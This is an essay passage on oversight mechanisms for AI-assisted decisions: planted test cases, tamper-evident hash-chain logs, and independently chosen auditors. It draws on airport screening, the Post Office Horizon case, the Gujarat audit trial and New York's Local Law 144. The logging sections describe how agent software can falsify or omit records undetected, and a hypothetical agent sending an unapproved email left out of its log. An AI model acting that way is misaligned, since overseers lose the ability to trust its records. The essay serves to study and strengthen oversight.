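Airports have tested their staff this way for years, but the idea is older. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Orrd (2000), in *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it for baggage screeners. The agency's chief scientific adviser for aviation security said computers had only recently become fast enough to do it.

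In threat image projection, a computer inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a fake. If it was, she inspects the scan again with the fake removed. Airports usually do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags. Besides measuring performance, it lets screeners see threats more often, which should help because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

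The largest body of evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed almost 1.2 million inserted threats seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through in their baggage. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score went with nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item.

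This is good evidence that the scores measure something useful. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another. But the scores overstated how well screeners would do against real items. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the inserted ones.

Judging one person also takes many tests. The inserted threats vary in difficulty, so a screener may get a low score because she happened to see hard ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, advised airports to pool results and use a large, representative set of images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and experts on testing recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences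 for the person. Buser and colleagues found that reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 inserted threats per screener. If that number carried over to the bank, an officer who reviews 40 files a day, two of them planted, would need about five months.

The number rose over the four years because the screeners' scores rose. When nearly everyone catches more than 90 percent of the fakes, the score hardly separates good screeners from mediocre ones. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had just got used to the pictures. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, and the researchers recommend replacing more of the easy ones.

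These results don't show that the tests made screeners try harder, because the study didn't compare the airport with one that had no inserted threats. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, but Buser and colleagues didn't examine the effect of this. The machines also didn't detect explosives automatically, so the screeners were searching for threats themselves rather than checking an AI's output. The airport data support using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, but the case for using them as an incentive rests mostly on the model.

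### When reviewers recognise the tests

A reviewer who can spot a planted case will save her effort for it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 X-ray images with fake threats inserted, all from the airport where they worked. The screeners considered 34 percent of them unrealistic. Some fakes seemed to pass through another object, and others were where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners found 65 percent of the images unrealistic when the fake was among loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent when it was inside a bag.

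A screener won't necessarily recognise an unrealistic image as a test. Suppose, though, that the loan officer can recognise a third of the planted errors at a glance. She corrects those and collects the bonus. Among the remaining cases, the chance that any one is planted falls from 5 percent to about 3.4 percent, so the effort that pays her best falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. She now catches 34 percent of the software's real errors, down from 50 percent. Her score on the planted ones rises from 50 percent to about 56 percent, because the obvious third take her almost no effort, and the bank pays her slightly more as a result.

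Yin and colleagues make the same point by replacing *ρ* in their formula with the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a case is planted. She has some incentive to check ordinary cases as long as she can't rule out that they are tests. If she can always tell which cases are planted, she has no reason to check the others.

Buser and colleagues warn of a related problem with immediate feedback. Screeners who only ever meet threats as tests may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat. They recommend frequent covert tests with real items as well. The bank's equivalent would be a fictitious customer who applies through a branch in the ordinary way.

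### Which overseers the tests constrain

Planted errors work best with reviewers who approve work carelessly to save effort, because a bonus for catching the errors can persuade them to check. The bonus could also weaken the goodwill of reviewers who were already careful, as fines for late pickup did among parents at day-care centres in Haifa.

A bonus achieves much less with the officer who wants to help but can't. The model excludes her because in it full effort catches every error. Suppose instead that her full effort catches only 40 percent of errors, so *q*(*e*) = 0.4*e*. The bank then needs a bonus of 25 instead of 10 to get an effort of 0.5, and she still catches only one error in five.

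In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of an AI agent that uses a computer missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Fatigue is another limit. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, described data from inserted threats in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes, although the tests were running the whole time. Breaks help, and a low score can at least show who needs a break or training. At many European airports, a screener who scores too low has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

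An officer who means harm can pass every test. If she takes a bribe to approve one application, she knows the applicant's name and won't mistake the file for a planted case. She can catch all 500 planted errors, earn the full bonus of 5,000 units, and still approve that application. Her perfect score may even make her manager less likely to suspect her.

Prejudice against a whole group is harder to hide. The bank can plant pairs of wrongful refusals that are identical except that one applicant has a foreign name. An officer who wants foreign applicants refused can't tell planted cases from real ones, so he has to treat foreign applicants fairly in both or leave a pattern in his scores. He might still give up the bonus to harm them, but the bank would then have evidence that it could not easily get from his ordinary files.

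Testing a loan officer with planted mistakes works only if the bank wants those mistakes caught. An officer who serves her employer's aims will catch whatever the bank counts as an error. If the bank profits from overpriced loans, nobody there will plant one as a mistake for her to find.

Managers who don't want errors found can also weaken the tests. Rapiscan, a scanner manufacturer, states on its *Threat Image Projection* page that a supervisor or manager can change how often false threats appear, which categories they come from and which images are in the library. A lending manager with similar powers could plant a few obvious errors each month, then show the regulator that his officers catch 98 percent of them. The officers would have little reason to complain, because easier tests would also make their bonuses easier to earn.

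Staff may also have good reasons to distrust the tests. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) studied an Italian airport where several organisations shared responsibility for security. She found that a change involving threat image projection had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance.

Someone outside the lending department should therefore choose the planted cases and decide how often they appear. Britain has a partial precedent in aviation security, where the defence company QinetiQ checks new libraries of false threats for quality and consistency on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport department, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Such an outsider could stop a manager from filling the library with easy cases, but the manager might still be able to delete bad scores.

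## Keeping records that operators cannot alter

If a lending manager can delete his officers' bad test scores, the regulator will see no sign of them. The same is true of refusals, overrides and changes to the cut-off score. Anyone who later investigates has to rely on the bank's records, and the people with the strongest reason to change those records may have access to them. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect later changes and deletions. This makes it harder for a loan officer to hide misconduct, though it can't make her honest.

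### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant and she complains eight months later. To find out what happened, an outsider needs these records:

| Record | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The income and debts that the software received | Whether the data was wrong, or somebody changed it later |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, cut-off 640 | Whether someone can run the same case again |
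| Output | Score 655, recommendation to approve | Whether the refusal came from the software or the officer |
| What the reviewer saw | The score and a summary, but not the bank statements | Whether the officer could have noticed an error |
| Who acted | The officer's account | Whom to ask |
| When | Opened at 10:14:05, refused at 10:14:09 | Whether there was time to read the file |
| Reason | "Unstable income" | Whether the explanation fits the evidence |

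In this invented case, the officer overruled the software after four seconds, without opening the statements she needed to check the reason she gave. The outsider now knows what to ask her, though this doesn't prove prejudice. What the reviewer saw is the easiest item to leave out of the record, because the software doesn't need it to produce a score.

The bank also has to record what its operators do with the system outside individual decisions, including searches for particular customers, exports of data, changes to settings or permissions, and any attempt to read or delete the log. Otherwise the log would track the loan officer's work closely but miss almost everything the head of lending does.

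Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap" for AI agents, in which an action carries a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

A log is also less useful if it omits the details of an action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to record the action requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. If the bank's analyst had an agent email customer records to someone, a log that met only this minimum would show that the agent had sent an email, but not to whom.

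### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, which works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a changed text almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If *r*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

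For example, suppose the engineer who entered a cut-off of 680 instead of the 640 approved by the risk department corrects it on Friday, and later wants to hide that it was ever 680. A toy hash function can calculate each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 10, adding the new cut-off, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

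| Entry | Cut-off entered | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 is changed to 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 680 | 84 | 44 |
| 3 | 640 | 25 | 13 |

If the engineer changes only the number in entry 2, anyone who redoes the sum gets 44 where the log has 84. If he also replaces the 84 with 44, entry 3 no longer matches, because the sum now gives 13 and the log has 25. He has to replace every later fingerprint as well, after which the false log is consistent.

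Only someone who noted the 25 beforehand can now show that the log has changed. That person must be independent of anyone who might want to change it. The bank's IT department could hold the number as a check on the engineer, but not on the chief executive, who can give the department orders. An outside auditor or a public timestamping service would be better. Either would need only the fingerprint to expose a change, but restoring the deleted entries takes a full copy of the log.

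The toy function has only 97 possible fingerprints, so the engineer could look for a false entry with the same fingerprint as the original, such as 583. Real systems use functions like SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry that matches.

Deleting the end of the log is easier than changing the middle. If the engineer removes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. The checking program in *PerceptFence* (2026), a tool that controls what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen, accepts a shortened log, even an empty one. The outsider should therefore keep the number of entries along with the latest fingerprint, as *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends for its log of safety checks on AI-assisted genome design. BioFirewall's software can check the log against that copy but does not provide outside storage, so each user has to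 arrange it.

How often the bank sends out the latest fingerprint also matters. If it sends one only at midnight, the engineer has twelve hours to rewrite an entry made at noon and hide the change. For AI-controlled robots, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests sending the fingerprint after every privileged action where the risk is high, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. The bank could send it after every change to the cut-off score and once an hour for ordinary loans.

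### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects entries only after they reach the log, so an unaltered log can still be missing important actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies. The log contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account.

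Zhao also proves that the agent's log alone can't confirm the firm's claim. If the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log, the log could be identical to one from an agent that sent only approved emails. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can't reliably confirm the claim. One unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the record of approvals is complete. To confirm it, an auditor needs a record from someone else that would have shown any violation.

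In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the software that runs AI agents and records what they did. They made one such program falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the program had calculated the fingerprints from the false entries.

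Records can also have gaps without any sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used program, as released. It rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models they tested.

To solve this, they tested a second record of the traffic between the agent software and the model, kept by a separate program. By comparing the two records, they detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another set of 115 altered records, careful human readers who had only the agent software's version noticed 37 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the originals. The researchers had made these alterations hard to spot, as an operator trying to hide something would.

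Jing found a more ordinary cause of missing entries while testing separated roles around an AI agent. When one process at a time wrote to the log, it was complete. When several wrote at once, some records disappeared without any warning:

| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed this by making each process lock the file, write its whole entry in one go and wait until the computer had stored it. No records were lost in the repeated tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines silently, so they would have gone unnoticed without a separate check that counted them.

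These measurements come from one machine and one implementation, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. But they show that a bank can lose records by accident on its busiest days. An operator who deliberately omits or deletes an entry can then believably claim that it was lost by accident.

A second record may already exist outside the bank. If the bank asks a credit bureau about every applicant, the bureau has its own list of enquiries. An auditor who finds 10,000 enquiries and 9,940 logged decisions knows that 60 need explaining. Some of those applicants may have withdrawn, but the bank can't hide the other cases by editing its own files. This protects better than the mail gateway in Zhao's example, which belongs to the same firm as the agent. The gateway can expose the team that runs the agent, but it may not help if the firm's management wants the email hidden.

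### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon, the non-AI accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in its branches in 2000, is a good example of what can happen when an organisation treats its records as proof against people who can't check them.

The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to balance their cash and stock against Horizon's figures every four or five weeks. When the figures showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

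More than 500 subpostmasters eventually sued. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) sets out the questions before the court, including whether the Post Office or Fujitsu, the company that operated Horizon, could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and whether the system logged them. The court found that Fujitsu could make such changes without the subpostmaster knowing. Green, Donnelly and colleagues, who represented the subpostmasters, report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled for their clients.

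An accused subpostmaster could look at the reports available in her branch, but the detailed audit data came from Fujitsu, and she depended on the Post Office, her accuser, to request it. Fujitsu charged the Post Office for retrieving the data, and the parties disputed whether this had discouraged the Post Office from asking.

Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* attributes the shortfalls to errors in Horizon, so it would be wrong to conclude that insiders stole the money or invented the losses. The hidden access mattered because the case against a subpostmaster was much weaker if someone else could have changed her accounts.

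A hash chain would have exposed later edits to Horizon's records, but it would also have preserved the software's mistakes. Comparing Horizon with outside records, such as a bank's own list of the payments made at a branch, could have exposed both the edits and the mistakes.

People inside both organisations could have raised the alarm. City AM reports that the public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Fujitsu employees knew of the bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. Managers still maintained the fiction that the data was accurate. By 2026, 611 convictions had been quashed under a 2024 Act of Parliament and victims had received about £1.44 billion, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

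### Logging duties in law and guidance

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Surapani and colleagues note that developers must also make their logs available to authorities. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's duties on human oversight.

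Six months would be too short for the applicant who complained after eight, unless other rules required the bank to keep the log longer. Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain or a copy held by someone else. Zhao objects that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

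The Singapore Consensus of 2026, which came out of a meeting of AI developers, academics and government institutes, goes further for AI agents. Under its auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards. Developers should record the agent's inputs, tool use, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident. The guidance is voluntary, and much depends on who counts as an authorised party. If the deployer decides, it could exclude anyone who might embarrass it.

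### What an approval entry proves

A log can show that a loan officer's account approved a file at 10:14, but not whether she thought about it. Surapani and colleagues argue that current methods reliably prove that the holder of a digital key signed something, but that more cryptography can't prove that a person understood and intended the result.

If the agent records the approvals for its own actions, it is doubtful whether a person even gave them. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issued permissions had no approval covering it. The email broke the firm's policy, although the user may well have meant to send it. The bank should therefore have a separate system record each approval and exactly what the person approved.

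The reason an officer types when refusing an application has the same weakness. If she falsely enters "unstable income", the log will preserve the false entry unaltered. The entry becomes useful when someone compares her refusals with the applicants' actual incomes.

The log needs a reader who doesn't answer to the officer whose decisions it records or to her manager. Suppose an auditor reads a random 1 percent of files and recognises every corrupt decision he reads. An officer who takes one bribe has a 1 percent chance of being caught. If she takes a hundred, his chance of reading at least one of those files is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If nobody reads the log, the chance is zero however good the hash chain is, and the staff will probably find that out.

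### Surveillance of staff and applicants

A more detailed log exposes more about people who have done nothing wrong. It holds applicants' incomes and debts and shows how long each officer spent on each file and when she was away from her desk. A thief would find all of this in one place, and a manager could use the log to make officers work faster, even though it was meant to check their work.

Designers have proposed several ways to limit what the log reveals. AuthGuard-R recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and keeping only what an investigation needs. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents by default, so that the bank could show an auditor one entry without opening the rest. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed limits on what AI agents may do, stores fingerprints of sensitive values instead of the values themselves. If the bank later reveals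 an applicant's salary, the auditor can check it against the fingerprint. But there are few plausible salaries, so a thief could calculate the fingerprint of each until one matches. To prevent this, the bank has to mix a secret random number into each fingerprint.

Deleting personal data seems to conflict with keeping a log from which nobody can delete anything. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries and their fingerprints, so the chain can still be verified. It also records the erasure in a new entry.

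These methods protect applicants better than staff, because an investigator needs the officer's name, decision and timing. Staff must rely mostly on rules about how the log is used. The bank could bar line managers from browsing the log, record everyone who opens it, and require a stated suspicion before anyone looks at one officer's history. The rules should also require someone whose decisions are not in the old files to approve erasing them, because a manager who can erase files in the name of privacy can also erase the evidence against himself.

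## Auditing by people the operator neither chooses nor pays

A complete and unaltered log restrains the head of lending only if somebody reads it and reports what it shows. The bank could hire an audit firm for this, but a firm that wants the same work next year has a reason to be lenient. Someone else, such as a regulator, could instead choose the auditor and pay the fee.

### When an audit deters

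Suppose the head of lending can gain £100,000 by selling poor applicants loans that break the pricing rules, but will lose £1,000,000 if the regulator finds out. If she cares only about money, she will keep to the rules as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than the gain, which here means a chance above 10 percent.

The regulator finds out only if somebody audits the loans, the auditor finds the fault, and the auditor reports it. If the chances of these are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, or 10.5 percent. Her expected penalty is then £105,000, which barely deters her. If the chance of an honest report falls to 0.4, the overall chance falls to 8.4 percent and the expected penalty to £84,000, so she would profit from breaking the rules.

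To catch a rule-breaker, an auditor has to visit, find the violation and report it. The chances of these steps multiply, so if one is very low, the overall chance of being caught is low too. Even a skilled auditor deters nobody if he never visits or keeps quiet about what he finds. A rule-breaker can therefore focus on whichever chance is easiest to lower, by arguing that the audit rules don't cover her software, hiding the evidence, or finding a lenient auditor.

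At 8.4 percent, the regulator could deter her again by raising the penalty to about £1.2 million. But a larger penalty also makes the auditor's silence worth more to her, so it may further reduce the chance of an honest report.

Deterrence also depends on who bears the penalty. If the bank pays the fine and the head of lending risks only a job worth £300,000 to her, her expected loss at 10.5 percent is £31,500, and she will go ahead. The calculation is less useful for predicting what people will do when they aren't after money. A bigoted loan officer may think the risk worth taking, or may not believe she is doing anything wrong. An audit is useful in her case mainly because it lets somebody else stop her.

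### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from pollution control. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have needed a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator in which a randomly chosen half of 473 factories no longer hired their own auditors.

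The old system had strict rules for auditors. They had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile factory. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

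The trial changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got about $700.

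Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took repeat readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have been making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

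The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80 percent but didn't eliminate them. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39 percent were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings at the same group of factories.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old. Better recruitment can't explain the difference, because these were the same firms, presumably with the same morals. They reported more truthfully when somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work.

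The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though this partly reflects a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the fall was about half as large.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Honest audits made detection more likely for every factory, but a factory slightly over the limit was still unlikely to be punished severely. The regulator used its severest measures, such as threatening to close a factory or cutting off its electricity, in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

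The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately if there were no repeat checks. If the checks were the only change, he would still gain from a reputation for leniency among the factories that might hire him. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which is some evidence that it had its own effect. But it began for every auditor in the new scheme at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

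### What carries over to AI audits

A bank that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that does, and the remedy could well be similar. Duflo and colleagues put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, although they call these numbers far from definitive.

Audits of AI systems are harder to check than audits of pollution. A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat it ten days later with the same kind of instrument. There is no single agreed measure of whether loan software is fair, so two honest auditors could choose different tests and reach different conclusions. If the regulator paid auditors for matching a second auditor's conclusion, they would have a reason to guess what that conclusion would be.

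Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated, though. A second auditor can recalculate refusal rates from the same records, run the same test applications through the software, or check the log's fingerprints against an outside copy. A regulator could tie the auditor's pay to these parts and not to the auditor's judgement on everything else.

Access is also harder to get. An engineer can sample waste water where it leaves the factory, but an auditor of loan software may see only what the bank shows him. The bank may not have much to show if it leases the software from a vendor, as most employers that use hiring software do. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring software in New York City, points out that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings.

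An operator who means harm could also prepare for the audit. Gujarat's factories knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters on those days. The bank could lower its cut-off score for the week of the audit. The engineers' surprise visits made such preparation harder in Gujarat, and a regulator could similarly send fictitious applicants to the bank at other times of the year.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people who repeated the readings started to collude with the auditors. The regulator also had a record of acting on what it learned. In the year before the trial, about one factory in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. Honest reports would have less effect under a regulator that did not act on them.

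### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test them every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

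The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the result, but the employer still chooses and pays him, as the factories did under Gujarat's old rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence he should collect and how he should interpret it.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and spent up to half an hour per employer looking for published audits and notices for candidates. Among 391 employers, they found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Some of the other employers may not have used hiring software, and some may have sent notices by email or hidden their reports.

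Employers can also decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. An employer can say its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, so the same software may need an audit at one company and not at another. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

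Outsiders have no good way to challenge this. *Null Compliance* is named for its finding that a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law. Token human oversight can also help an employer avoid an outside audit. If a recruiter follows the score every time but the company's procedures describe it as a minor factor, the company can claim that the tool is exempt.

### Audits that employers kept to themselves

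Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and didn't publish it, according to *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study based on interviews with 16 people involved in the scheme. The interviewees also said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. In the reports that employers did publish, only nine of 386 ratios were that low.

This is what one would expect if employers published only flattering audits, but it doesn't prove that they hid the bad results. Those that published may have used better tools, or their auditors may have measured wrongly. One employer published a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it from its website. It may have stopped using the software in New York, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

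An employer with a bad result can have a good financial reason to break the law. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing, so the employer's lawyers may advise it to risk the fine.

The auditors in these cases may have been honest. They found the fault and reported it, but only to the client. In Gujarat, the audit report went to the regulator as well as to the factory. New York could likewise require auditors to send every report straight to the city.

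The published reports also have gaps. The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. Employers left out 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly ones for Indigenous groups. The statistical reason is sound, but a tool could treat a small group very badly and the audit would not show it. Some employers published the same report as their software vendor, so the 18 audits amounted to only 13 different reports.

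### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Its commissioner, Mayuga (2025), testified to a city council committee that employers may not use a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. But the department relied on complaints, and a job seeker is unlikely to know that a tool ranked her, let alone whether the law covers it.

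In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called the system ineffective, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department.

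The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement among the Comptroller's findings.

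These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the law deters. If a quarter of calls get through and the department recognises one problem in 17, a job seeker's valid phone complaint has about a 1.5 percent chance of leading to action (0.25 × 1/17). Even with a full year's fine of $547,500, the employer's expected penalty is about $8,000. The true figure could be higher, because people can complain in other ways and some of the 17 problems may not be violations. It could also be much lower, because somebody has to complain first. When *Null Compliance* came out in 2024, it reported no known complaints.

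The Comptroller, whom the department had neither chosen nor paid, repeated the department's work on the same documents and got a very different answer. This was roughly the check that the engineers provided on Gujarat's auditors. DLA Piper reports that the department agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures for complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. Demonstrations would help with tools that an employer claims are exempt, since the department could see how recruiters use the scores. By then, the law had been in force for almost two and a half years.

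### Notified bodies in the EU and a register in California

The EU AI Act uses notified bodies, which are organisations that a national authority has approved to certify products. But under Article 43, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including loan and hiring software, assess their own compliance without a notified body.

The main exception is biometric systems. A developer must have its system assessed by an approved body, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the official technical standards. The developer can choose any notified body and pays for the assessment. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead, so the developer cannot choose its assessor.

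The Act makes it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient assessor. A developer must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. They must also be independent of the developers they assess. But a body known to be strict could still lose business, because developers can choose a more lenient one before they apply anywhere.

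Notified bodies have better access than New York's auditors. They can see all the data the developer used to train and test the system. They can also examine the model itself, but only if other checks have proved insufficient. The Act doesn't require them to publish their full assessments.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat trial | Local Law 144 | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Employer | Usually the developer, from approved bodies |
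| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Employer | Developer |
| Who checks the auditor | Regulator, rarely in practice | Engineers who repeat 20 percent of readings | City department, by reviewing published audits | National authority |
| What the auditor can examine | The factory's emissions | The factory's emissions | Left largely open by the rules | Training and test data, and the model if necessary |
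| Who receives the result | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | Employer, which must publish a summary | Developer, with notice of refusals to the authority and other bodies |

Nobody yet knows how well notified bodies will do this work, because the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The usual European arrangement for choosing and paying auditors is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the trial. It relies more on approval and supervision, though Gujarat formally had both too.

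California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits and allowing the public to report auditors' misconduct to the agency. A public register would make repeated complaints about the same auditor easier to notice. But complaints work best when someone knows the auditor has wronged them. If the auditor and the client both want a lenient audit, neither has a reason to complain.

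### Too few competent auditors

Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can do the work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI auditing is a much newer trade. *Null Compliance* gives the search for an auditor as one reason an employer covered by the law might not have published anything yet.

A regulator may therefore have to choose between a specialist hired by the bank and a less experienced auditor assigned by the regulator. Suppose the specialist finds 70 percent of faults and reports 40 percent of those he finds, while the assigned auditor finds only 50 percent but reports 80 percent of them. If each has a 30 percent chance of auditing the bank, the chance of detection is 8.4 percent with the specialist and 12 percent with the assigned auditor. In the example of the head of lending, only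 the assigned auditor deters her. But he has to find at least 42 percent of faults to deter her, and someone who has never examined this kind of software may well find fewer.

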